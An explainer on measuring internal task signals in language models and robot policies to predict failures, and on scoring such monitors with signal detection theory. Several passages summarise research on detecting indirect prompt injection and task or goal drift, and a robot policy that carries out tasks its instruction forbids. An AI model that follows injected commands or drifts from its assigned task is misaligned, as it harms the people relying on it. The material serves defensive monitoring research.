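# Using internal task-signal strength to predict when a deployed model will fail

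## What is a task signal, and how is it read from a running model?

A task signal is the part of a neural network's internal activity that represents which task the network is doing. Large language models have such a signal, and so do the robot policies that engineers build on them. For example, suppose one user asks a model for the capital of Japan and another asks for its currency. Both prompts contain the word "Japan", so something inside the network must differ for the answers to differ. Since 2023, researchers have located that difference in several models, copied it from one prompt into another, and measured its size while the model runs.

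Engineers are interested in measuring the task signal because it might warn them of failures. If the signal weakens, or shifts toward another task, shortly before a model makes an error or leaves its assignment, an operator watching it could stop the model or hand the case to a person in time. Whether the signal behaves this way has to be tested empirically, and the evidence is easy to misread because most of the work on predicting failure from a network's internals doesn't measure the task signal.

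### Activations, heads and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), gives each token a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to each vector. The running total at a token position is called the residual stream, and the numbers the network computes at a given layer and position are called its activations. In OpenVLA, a robot policy that turns a camera image and a written instruction into arm movements, the residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at every position.

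Two sorts of component do the adding. A multilayer perceptron transforms the vector at one position without regard to the others. An attention head moves information between positions: it compares the current token with itself and every earlier one, gives each a weight, with all the weights summing to one, and copies over a mixture of their contents in those proportions. For the last token of a prompt, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the computation as

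$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the perceptron's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. Since this is a plain sum, a researcher can single out one head's contribution, measure its length, or swap it for a contribution saved from another run. GPT-J, a small open model that served for much of the early work, has 28 layers of 16 heads, which makes 448 such contributions at each token.

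### How a prompt sets the task

Given the prompt "France → Paris, Italy → Rome, Japan →", a language model will usually continue with "Tokyo", although the prompt never mentions capitals. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether the model condenses the examples into a single vector. They ran prompts with a dummy word as the final query and saved the residual stream at the last arrow, at an intermediate layer. They then gave the model a new query and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the residual stream at that arrow with the saved vector. Across 18 tasks, the model kept about 80–90% of its accuracy with examples, while the query alone reached only 10–20%.

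They called the saved vector a task vector, and two further results support the name. When the prompt's examples showed one task and the inserted vector came from another, the model mostly performed the inserted task (77% to 95% accuracy over three pairs of tasks). When they translated the country-to-capital vector into the model's vocabulary, the ten closest tokens included "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", so the vector carries some information about the expected answers as well as the rule.

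Todd and colleagues traced the same sort of representation to particular heads. For each task they averaged every head's output over many example prompts. They then ran the model on prompts with scrambled answers, replaced one head's output at a time with its average, and recorded how far the probability of the right answer rose. The heads with the largest effect across tasks form a set $\mathcal{A}$, of only ten heads in GPT-J, and the function vector of task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

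$$v_t = \sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

Adding this vector to GPT-J's residual stream raised its accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, averaged over six tasks, including country-to-capital. The test covered only questions the model could already answer when given ten examples, so the vector triggers an ability the model already has.

However, deployed systems mostly receive instructions rather than lists of examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extended the extraction procedure to written instructions, and it picked out mostly different heads. A monitor that reads heads chosen on example prompts could therefore miss much of the signal. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*,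 did find some overlap between the two kinds of prompt in what they call lexical task heads, whose outputs translate into words for the task, such as "cities" for "The capital city of Japan is".

All these tasks end after a word or so. The best evidence on longer tasks comes from *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026). They had a 32-billion-parameter coding model write programs in two to four steps, and found 122 heads whose combined output encodes the next step. Three tokens before the model began to write that step, a description decoded from those heads matched the coming code at least 90% of the time. The encoding then persisted while the model wrote the step. A transformer has no memory that carries over by itself from token to token, and Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the prompt and comparing it with the progress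 so far. If they are right, the task signal late in a long run depends on how well the model last re-read its goal, which is one reason to think the signal could fade.

### Four measures of strength

Task-signal strength is any single number that measures how strongly the task is present in the model's activations. There are at least four ways to compute one, and they measure slightly different things.

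The simplest is the size of the outputs of chosen heads. For a set of heads $\mathcal{A}$,

$$S_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{A}} \lVert a_{\ell j}\rVert_2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length of a vector. Yang and colleagues use this measure on their lexical task heads. A length is blind to content, though. In the Llama model that they studied, one and the same head produces "cities" for questions about capitals and "companies" for questions about manufacturers, and its output might be equally long in both cases. The measure needs a separate check that the heads are occupied with the right task.

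Projection on a direction takes content into account. Let $\mu_A$ be the average activation over runs of task A and $\mu_B$ the average over runs of other tasks. Then

$$S_{\text{proj}} = \frac{h\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B)}{\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert_2}$$

tells how far the current activation $h$ lies toward A. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, computed such differences of means for OpenVLA, though they wanted to steer the robot with them. At layers 12 to 20 the attempt failed in all 68 rollouts (a rollout is one run of the robot from start to finish). A direction may thus separate two tasks on average without being one that the policy acts on.

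Cosine similarity, a closely related measure, uses the angle between the current activation and a saved reference and ignores length. Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to track each programming step and found that the similarity gradually fell as the step neared completion. A monitor that treated every fall as a sign of trouble would therefore raise a false alarm whenever the model finished a step.

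The confidence of a task decoder is the third measure. A decoder is a classifier with one weight vector $w_k$ and one offset $b_k$ for each task $k$ on a fixed list, and it converts an activation into probabilities:

$$S_{\text{dec}} = p(k\mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_k\cdot h+b_k}}{\sum_i e^{\,w_i\cdot h+b_i}}$$

Srivastava and Aqlan fitted a classifier for ten tasks that share a single simulated scene. Their monitor subtracts the log-probability of the most likely task the instruction allows from that of the most likely task it rules out. The score therefore rises when the signal for the allowed task is weak, and also when the signal for a ruled-out task has replaced it. Because the probabilities must sum to one over the listed tasks, a robot that did something unlisted would still receive a listed label.

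The last measure leaves the content of the activations aside and looks at where the heads are reading. In Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, the score is

$$S_{\text{att}} = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(\ell,j)\in H}\;\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i^{\ell j}$$

where $I$ is the set of instruction tokens, $\alpha_i^{\ell j}$ is the attention weight from the prompt's last token to token $i$, and $H$ is a set of heads that lose interest in the instruction when somebody hides a rival command in the accompanying text. Their published code, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out, in fact divides each head's attention to the instruction by its attention to instruction and data together.

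More attention to the instruction does not always mean a stronger task signal. In *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) added harmless constraints to mathematics problems that models had already solved, and counted how often constraint tokens were among the most attended ones. Failed answers showed more attention to the constraints than successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end of the answer. Kawasaki and Lee found that 41.7% of heads in a small Qwen model working with long tool outputs shifted attention toward the user's instruction under attack.

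### Linear probes, and what they learn from

A task decoder is a linear probe, a small classifier whose only input is a model's activations. To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on many cases, saves the activation $h$ at a chosen layer and token, and labels each one. For a yes-or-no label, the probe computes $P(y=1\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training leaves the model unchanged and picks the $w$ and $b$ that make the recorded labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights in $w$. The penalty makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns, which is a risk because an activation has thousands of entries and there may be only a few hundred cases.

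Testing a probe requires cases that were not used to fit it. For agents (models that act over many steps, often with tools), a random split is not enough, because attempts at the same task can end up in both the fitting and test sets. The probe can then predict failure by matching a test attempt to a hard task from the fitting set. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) therefore keeps all attempts at a task in the same set. It also compares the probe with a baseline that uses only the length of the transcript so far.

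What a probe measures depends on the labels used to train it. A task decoder learns from labels that name the task, so its confidence is a measure of the task signal. A failure probe learns from labels that record whether the run failed, so it will use whatever in the activations correlates with failure, such as signs of a difficult question, an unfamiliar word or an overly long transcript. Its success therefore does not show that the task signal weakened. Because a task decoder is not trained on failure labels, any link between its confidence and failure needs separate proof, even if it decodes the task well.

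*Goal-Drift Probes* uses both kinds on a language-model agent doing household chores in a text simulation. One set of probes identifies the agent's task with 83.4% balanced accuracy. Another predicts failure three steps ahead with an AUROC of 0.989. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, so guessing would give 0.5. The failure probes' result does not depend on how accurately the first set identifies the task.

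Srivastava and Aqlan changed OpenVLA's instruction while the robot was moving, and in 17 scored rollouts the robot completed a goal other than the new one. Their goal probe identified these rollouts with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.75 for a success probe at the same layer. Seventeen rollouts is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because a robot competently doing the wrong thing looks in many respects like one that is succeeding.

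### What there is to predict

"Failure" covers at least three outcomes, and a weak task signal is not an equally plausible sign of each.

A model can give a wrong answer while performing the right task. If it names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it has interpreted the request correctly but lacks the fact or failed to retrieve it, so its task signal may still be strong. Other wrong answers come from confusion about the request, and the task signal can help detect only these.

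A multi-step task fails when the run ends without reaching its goal. In all 79 of OpenVLA's failures under ordinary instructions, the robot stalled and completed nothing. The cause may be a problem with grip or vision, or an early slip, and the model may still represent the goal in all of these cases.

A model is off task when it competently pursues something other than its assigned task. Srivastava and Aqlan told the robot what not to do, with instructions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove", and in 95 of 120 rollouts it carried out the forbidden task. The goal probe gave similar readings with and without the "not". The signal was strong but pointed at the wrong task, so a monitor that measured only strength would not have flagged the failure. In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues use the term task drift for a departure from the user's instructions caused by outside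 text. They look for it by comparing the last token's activations before and after the model reads that text. Goal drift is slower, with an agent departing from its objective over many steps. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) studies it in simulated stock trading and scores how far the agent has strayed over the final ten steps.

### What an early warning must do

A number that correlates with failure can serve as a warning only if it comes before the failure, early enough for somebody to react. This is hard to establish because a probe may respond to a situation in which failures are common without carrying any information about the model's next action. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested three ways of predicting harmful actions from a model's internals, in three model families, and report negative results for all of them.

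The number must also give an observer information they don't already have. For OpenVLA, a probe that used only the camera image and the instruction text detected when the model ignored an instruction about as well as the probe on internal activations did (AUROC 0.87 against 0.88 within pairs of tasks).

People will act on alarms only if enough of them are true, which depends on both the monitor and how rare failures are. In an extreme case from the same robot, the goal probe flagged all 95 forbidden actions under the "do not" instructions, but it also flagged all 25 rollouts in which the robot stalled and violated nothing. It therefore did no better than a rule that searches the instruction for the word "not".

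The relation must hold outside the conditions in which it was fitted, and the evidence for this is mixed. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a linear probe on harmless commands hidden in encyclopedia paragraphs, and it detected malicious commands of kinds it had not seen in training with an AUROC above 0.99. Kawasaki and Lee trained similar probes on four collections of such attacks. The probes scored 0.87 to 0.99 on new cases from the collection they were trained on, but averaged 0.58 on the other collections.

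Finally, acting on the warning must lead to better outcomes than ignoring it. Interrupting a run has drawbacks, and some runs that look bad would have recovered. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) takes the right sort of approach. It finds that an agent's successful and failed runs begin to diverge at the third step, and it intervenes once, at that step. Testing whether the intervention helps requires comparing the outcomes of runs with and without it, because a detection score only measures how well failures are predicted.

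## How is a warning signal scored, and what does a good score promise?

An operator who watches the task signal, or any other warning score, must choose how bad the score can get before an alarm goes off. An alarm that waits for a very bad score misses failures, while one that goes off too easily interrupts runs that were going well. Signal detection theory separates this choice from the quality of the score. The theory first appeared in engineering papers in 1954, and David Green and John Swets set it out for psychologists in *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966). Most of the metrics that failure-prediction studies report, including the AUROC, come from this theory. It also explains how a monitor can have an AUROC of 0.90 and still raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

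### Two distributions and a criterion

*Signal Detection Theory*, a modern handbook chapter by Landy, describes the theory's basic experiment, in which an observer decides on each trial whether a faint stimulus is present. The observer's evidence is a single number, $x$, which varies by chance from trial to trial but tends to be larger when the stimulus is present. For a failure monitor, failure takes the place of the stimulus and $x$ is the warning score. The "signal" in the theory's sense is therefore the failure, not the task signal, and a weak task signal would be evidence of failure. A monitor of task-signal strength would reverse the sign of the strength, so that a higher score means failure is more likely.

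The standard model assumes that the scores of successes and the scores of failures each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with means $\mu_s$ and $\mu_f$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Sensitivity, or d-prime, is the distance between the means in units of that standard deviation:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_f-\mu_s}{\sigma}$$

The criterion $c$ is the score above which the monitor raises an alarm. If we rescale the scores so that successes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$ are

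$$H=\Phi(d'-c),\qquad F=\Phi(-c)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. Writing $z$ for the inverse of $\Phi$ and eliminating $c$ gives $d' = z(H)-z(F)$, so one pair of rates is enough to estimate sensitivity. Landy works through an observer who reports a stimulus on 47 of 60 trials that have one and on 21 of 60 that don't. The rates are 78% and 35%, and $d'$ is $0.78+0.39=1.17$.

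Raising the criterion lowers both rates, since fewer failures and fewer successes then exceed it. If Landy's observer became strict enough to cut false alarms to 10%, the hit rate would fall to about 46%, although $d'$ would still be 1.17. A hit rate therefore can't be interpreted without its false-alarm rate. In a small test, a monitor may catch every failure, which gives a hit rate of 1, and $z(1)$ is infinite. Landy recommends adding half a case to each of the four counts (hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences), so $d'$ in a small sample depends partly on the correction.

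### The ROC curve

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the hit rate and false-alarm rate at every possible criterion. Suppose a monitor scored ten runs, four of which failed. The table lists the runs from highest score to lowest. Each row gives the two rates if the monitor raises an alarm for every run with that score or higher. The last column gives precision, the share of alarms that are true.

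| Score | Outcome | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | failure | 1/4 | 0/6 | 1/1 |
| 0.85 | failure | 2/4 | 0/6 | 2/2 |
| 0.74 | success | 2/4 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| 0.66 | failure | 3/4 | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.58 | success | 3/4 | 2/6 | 3/5 |
| 0.47 | success | 3/4 | 3/6 | 3/6 |
| 0.41 | failure | 4/4 | 3/6 | 4/7 |
| 0.33 | success | 4/4 | 4/6 | 4/8 |
| 0.20 | success | 4/4 | 5/6 | 4/9 |
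| 0.12 | success | 4/4 | 6/6 | 4/10 |

The curve starts where both rates are zero. For each row of the table, from top to bottom, it moves up a quarter for a failure or right a sixth for a success. The curve for a score with no information would follow the diagonal on average, and the curve for a perfect score would go straight up before turning right.

The area under this curve is the AUROC. It divides into four horizontal strips, one for each failure. Each strip is a quarter high and as long as the share of successes that scored below that failure, so the lengths are 6/6, 6/6, 5/6 and 3/6. The areas of the strips add up to 20/24, or 0.83. There are 24 ways to pair a failure with a success, and the failure has the higher score in 20 of them, so the area equals the probability that a random failure outscores a random success. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under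 a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, made this interpretation familiar in medicine, with diseased and healthy patients in place of failures and successes. They also pointed out that the Wilcoxon statistic, an older rank test, estimates the same area. Psychologists know the result as Green's relationship, which equates the area with the share of right answers an observer gives when shown one stimulus of each kind and asked which is which. Miller, Scurfield and colleagues (2002) rederived it in *Nonparametric Relationships between Single-Interval and Two-Interval Forced-Choice Tasks*.

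The relationship leads directly to a formula for normal distributions. Let $X_f$ be the score of a random failure, with mean $d'$ and variance 1, and $X_s$ the score of a random success, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their difference is also normal. Its mean is $d'$ and, because the variances of independent quantities add, its variance is 2. Hence

$$\text{AUROC}=P(X_f-X_s>0)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

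An AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to $d'=\sqrt2\times1.28=1.81$.

### When the two variances differ

Equal variances are a convenience, and real scores often lack them. Keep the successes at mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but let failures have mean $\Delta$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$. The same argument about differences now gives

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{1+\sigma_f^2}}\right),\qquad z(H)=\frac{\Delta+z(F)}{\sigma_f}$$

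The second equation implies that a plot of $z(H)$ against $z(F)$ is a straight line with slope $1/\sigma_f$, the ratio of the two standard deviations. The equal-variance model requires a slope of 1. Swets reported that measured ROC curves are close to straight on these axes but vary in slope, and concluded that $d'$ is an unreliable index.

The slope makes a large difference when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a score with an AUROC of 0.90 catches 30% of failures if failures and successes have equal variances, 50% if failures are one and a half times as spread out as successes, and 12% if they are only two-thirds as spread out. At a hit rate of 80%, the three cases are almost indistinguishable, with false-alarm rates between 15% and 17%. AUROC alone therefore does not determine the hit rate at a low false-alarm rate, so a study of an early warning should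 report that hit rate too.

Unequal variances also weaken the case for a single threshold. If scores vary more among failures than among successes, both extremely low and extremely high scores are more likely to come from a failure than from a success. Landy notes that the best rule then uses two criteria and raises an alarm when a score falls outside them. A monitor of the task signal would then treat an unusually strong signal as a warning too.

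### Ten thousand tasks

Suppose a deployed model performs 10,000 tasks and fails 2% of them, giving 200 failures and 9,800 successes. Its monitor has an AUROC of 0.90, and the scores for failures and successes are normally distributed with equal variance. The operator wants to catch 80% of the failures. Since $z(0.80)=0.84$, $z(F)=0.84-1.81=-0.97$, which is a false-alarm rate of about 17%. The monitor then raises 160 true alarms and about 1,630 false ones, so its precision is 160 out of about 1,790, or about 9%.

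A stricter criterion raises precision but misses more failures. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor raises 98 false alarms and catches only about 30% of the failures (61 of them), so its precision is about 38%. For half the alarms to be true, the operator would have to tighten the criterion until the monitor caught only about a fifth of the failures.

With the same monitor and the same 80% hit rate but a model that fails 30% of its tasks, there are 2,400 true alarms and about 1,160 false ones, and precision rises to 67%. The relation is Bayes' theorem with $\pi$ for the base rate, the share of all tasks that fail:

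$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi H}{\pi H+(1-\pi)F}$$

The next table applies it to four levels of AUROC, always with a hit rate of 80% and equal variances.

| AUROC | $d'$ | False-alarm rate | Precision, 2% fail | Precision, 30% fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.95 | 46% | 3% | 43% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 17% | 9% | 67% |
| 0.96 | 2.48 | 5% | 24% | 87% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.7% | 69% | 98% |

The rows for 0.75 and 0.96 match the success probe and the goal probe that Srivastava and Aqlan compared on OpenVLA. The goal probe scores much higher, but if the robot rarely pursued a wrong goal, three in four of its alarms would still be false. Raising AUROC from 0.96 to 0.99 cuts the false alarms to about a seventh, so small differences matter a great deal in the upper range.

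It might seem that an operator could simply pick the criterion that makes the fewest mistakes. Signal detection theory has a formula for it. The monitor should raise an alarm when the score is more likely under failure than under success by at least the odds against failure, here 49 to 1. With equal variances that puts the criterion at

$$c=\frac{d'}{2}+\frac{1}{d'}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

which is 3.05 for this monitor. It would catch 21 failures and raise 11 false alarms, so that it would be wrong 190 times in 10,000. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be wrong 200 times. When failures are rare, then, accuracy hardly distinguishes a fairly good monitor from none, and a lenient criterion makes sense only if a missed failure costs much more than an interruption. Leaving the threshold to an operator's instinct has its own risk, because, as Landy reports, people move their criterion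 in the right direction when one outcome is rare but usually not far enough.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. It begins with a medical test that gives the correct result for 99% of people who have a disease and 99% of people who don't. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having it. Most people guess far higher because they overlook how many healthy people take the test.

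Axelsson imagines a small computer installation that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. If a detector recognised every intrusive record and had a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be true. If it recognised only 70% of intrusive records at the same false-alarm rate, precision would fall only to 58%. But a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would reduce precision to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson concludes that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. He also cites studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships, suggesting that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. There were no such experiments on computer security, so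 the exact tolerance is a guess.

The argument also applies to language models and robots, but many models fail far more often than computer networks are attacked, which makes high precision easier to achieve. Any monitor can match the base rate of failure by sounding the alarm every time, so precision has to be compared with that rate. For example, the goal probe that flagged all 120 of OpenVLA's "do not" rollouts, including stalls, had a precision of 79% because 95 of the 120 rollouts were violations.

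An early warning system usually checks a run many times, and each check can raise a false alarm. If an agent's task takes 50 steps and the monitor has a 1% false-alarm rate per step, about 40% of successful runs will set off at least one alarm, assuming errors at different steps are independent. In practice, neighbouring steps have similar activations, so their errors tend to occur together and the true figure will be lower. The per-step and per-task rates still differ, so studies of agents need to state which one they measured.

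### Precision-recall curves

An ROC curve leaves out the base rate, so it does not show the many false alarms in the example above. A precision-recall curve shows them by plotting precision against the hit rate, which this literature calls recall, at every criterion. Its points are in the last column of the ten-run table. An uninformative score produces a flat line at the base rate, which is 0.5 when half the cases are failures and 0.02 when 2% are.

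Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated a classifier on 1,000 positive cases with either 1,000 or 10,000 negative ones. Its ROC curve was the same for both data sets. But at the point where it caught half the positives and wrongly flagged 16% of the negatives, about 75% of its alarms were true in the first data set and only 25% in the second. They also reanalysed programs that search a worm's genome for a rare kind of gene, with 111 true genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the best AUROC, 0.89, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.05. Another program had a lower AUROC, 0.77, but a larger precision-recall area, 0.11, so which of the two ranked higher depended on the measure.

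Such a reversal is possible because the AUROC weights all false-alarm rates equally, including those no operator would accept, while precision on rare cases depends on the few highest scores. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulations, two classifiers had the same AUROC of 0.8, but one ranked many more true positives at the top. The precision-recall curve is more informative than the ROC curve when failures are rare, the test data contain them at a realistic rate, and the operator can follow up only a few alarms.

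Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, argue against treating this advice as a rule. In their simulations, a given classifier's area under the ROC curve (AUROC) stayed constant as the share of positives fell from 50% to 1%, whereas its area under the precision-recall curve changed drastically. Subtracting the baseline, dividing by it or rescaling did not make the precision-recall areas comparable across data sets. When the top of the ranking matters most, they recommend computing the area under the ROC curve only up to a low false-alarm rate, such as 10%. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, warn that the precision-recall area can unfairly favour improvements in groups where positives are common over improvements in groups where they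 are rare. A developer who tuned a failure monitor to maximise this area could improve warnings on tasks the model often fails while neglecting those it seldom fails.

Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they have different needs in mind. The ROC curve is better for comparing monitors tested on different data. An operator deciding whether to switch a monitor on needs its precision at the expected base rate, which can be calculated from any point on the ROC curve with the formula above. The reverse danger, overstated precision, is common in research on failure prediction, where a balanced test set makes it easy to train a probe. The monitor in the 10,000-task example would have a precision of 83% on a set in which half the runs fail, but only 9% at the base rate in that example.

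### Judging one's own correctness

So far we have discussed detecting a state of the world, which psychologists call type 1 detection. In type 2 detection, the observer judges whether their own decision was correct. For example, a person first says whether a face was present in a noisy picture and then how sure they are. High confidence after a right answer counts as a hit, and high confidence after a wrong one counts as a false alarm. Varying the level of confidence that counts as high produces a type 2 ROC curve.

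Deciding which goal a robot is pursuing is close to a type 1 problem, because the goal is a fact about the robot whether or not things go well. Predicting whether a model's answer is right is a type 2 problem, and type 2 scores depend on how hard the original task was. Suppose an ideal observer chooses between two equally likely stimuli and bases both the choice and the confidence on the same evidence. With $d'=1$, the observer is right 69% of the time and the type 2 AUROC is 0.66. With $d'=3$, these rise to 93% and 0.90, although the observer uses the evidence perfectly in both cases. The AUROC is higher on the easier task because errors arise only when the evidence is close to the borderline, which makes them easy to recognise, while on a hard task many right answers are borderline too.

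Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced the measure meta-$d'$ in 2012 to correct for this. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio. If the ratio is 1, the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the decision, and if it is below 1, they use only part of it. The ratio can exceed 1 if more information arrives after the decision. A probe's ratio might also exceed 1 if the probe has access to activations that the model's answer did not use.

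Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Each model did 10,000 to 20,000 trials per task. The M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had useful but imperfect knowledge of their own errors. The type 2 AUROC largely followed $d'$, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on the speech-or-writing task than DeepSeek had on sentiment, but a lower AUROC because its task was harder. The gap between an AUROC of 0.90 for predicting errors on one benchmark and 0.70 on another may therefore reflect differences between the benchmarks more than differences between the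 probes.

Servajean and Servajean also told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion, measured from the midpoint between the two distributions, was below −0.6 when one answer was risky and above 0.6 when the other was. The other two models usually shifted in the same direction. A model that reports its own likely failures may also become stricter or more lenient depending on how its prompt is worded, and a change in its hit rate for that reason would not show better self-knowledge.

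Meta-$d'$ is of limited use for most deployed systems because they do something other than choose between two answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a simpler measure, type 2 $d'$, for general-knowledge questions. The model answers and then says yes or no to a question about its answer, and type 2 $d'$ compares how often it says yes after right and wrong answers. This measure works for open questions but, unlike meta-$d'$, doesn't correct for difficulty. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) keeps meta-$d'$ and varies the scale on which models state their confidence. The scale matters because more than 78% of the ratings in that study on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers, as reported in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026).

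Cacioli tested four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on factual questions, collecting 224,000 answers and using the average log-probability of each answer's tokens as the confidence score. On trivia questions, the type 2 AUROC was between 0.76 and 0.85. The slopes of the ROC curves on normal axes ranged from 0.78 to 1.18, so the equal-variance assumption fails for some of these models, and in different directions. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites M-ratios that Cacioli had computed for such questions, but his July 2026 revision abandons them. An open question has no pair of alternatives from which to compute a type 1 $d'$. If the data are forced into that form, $d'$ and meta-$d'$ come from the same table of confidence and correctness, and their ratio is close to 1 however well the model's confidence tracks its correctness. Cacioli replaced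 the ratio with the share of the uncertainty about correctness that the confidence score removes, which was 15% to 30% on trivia questions. This measure ranked the four models in the same order as the AUROC.

The same revision corrected a fault in the labels. The grading program often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After the correction, Mistral's AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79, moving it from first to third among the four models, and an earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence no longer held. Labeling errors like these can distort any failure monitor's score, because its hits and false alarms are counted against the record of which runs failed.

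## Is the task signal weaker when a model gets a task wrong?

On average, a language model represents a task more weakly on prompts it gets wrong than on prompts it gets right, at least for short tasks such as naming a capital or an antonym. Strengthening the representation by hand corrects some of the failures. It is much less clear whether a weak signal can predict which particular prompt will fail, as an alarm must.

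### Lexical task heads

Most of the direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who studied why a model's accuracy depends so heavily on the wording of the prompt. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the antonyms of one set of words, some prompts produced four times as many right answers as others.

To find where the model represents the task, they translated the output of every attention head into words. A language model ends with a matrix $W_U$ that turns the final residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary. A head's output is a vector of the same length, so the same matrix works on it too:

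$$\text{scores}_{\ell j}=W_U\,a_{\ell j}$$

The highest-scoring tokens give a rough description of what the head adds. Yang and colleagues call a head a lexical task head for a given prompt if at least one of its ten highest-scoring tokens is on a prepared list of words for the task. For country-to-capital, the list includes "city", "cities" and "capital". A head counts as a lexical task head for a style of prompt if it passes this test on at least 10% of the prompts in that style.

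These criteria are lenient, and the word lists depend on judgement. As a check, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Grok 4.2 Beta write their own lists, which identified similar heads. But a head may represent the task in a form that doesn't translate into words. Lexical task heads hardly overlap with the heads that produce function vectors, so measuring only the lexical task heads misses part of the task signal.

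The experiments covered 13 models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and 17 short tasks, such as forming plurals, translating words and matching products to their producers. Each task had two prompt styles, one with worked examples and one with a written instruction. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model used for the main results, the two styles shared an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads. A monitor could therefore track much the same heads however a user phrased the request. But the comparison used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

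### Correct and incorrect prompts

Yang and colleagues then compared prompts that led to right answers with prompts that led to wrong ones. The correct prompts activated more lexical task heads, and those heads' output vectors were longer on average. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt. Adding examples usually raised accuracy and activated more lexical task heads, or activated them more strongly. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or the strength of their outputs.

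Neither result shows how often a weak signal would identify a failing prompt. Yang and colleagues report no AUROC, hit rate or false-alarm rate for individual prompts, and the appendix comparing successes with failures shows only differences between averages.

The signal can be clearly weaker on average when a model fails and still predict failures poorly. Suppose the signal averages 10 on correct prompts and 9 on failed ones, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. With 100 prompts in each group, the difference is 3.5 times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. But $d'$ is only 0.5, which gives an AUROC of 0.64. A monitor that raised a false alarm on 10% of the correct prompts would catch about 22% of the failures. Collecting more prompts would make the difference more certain without improving the monitor.

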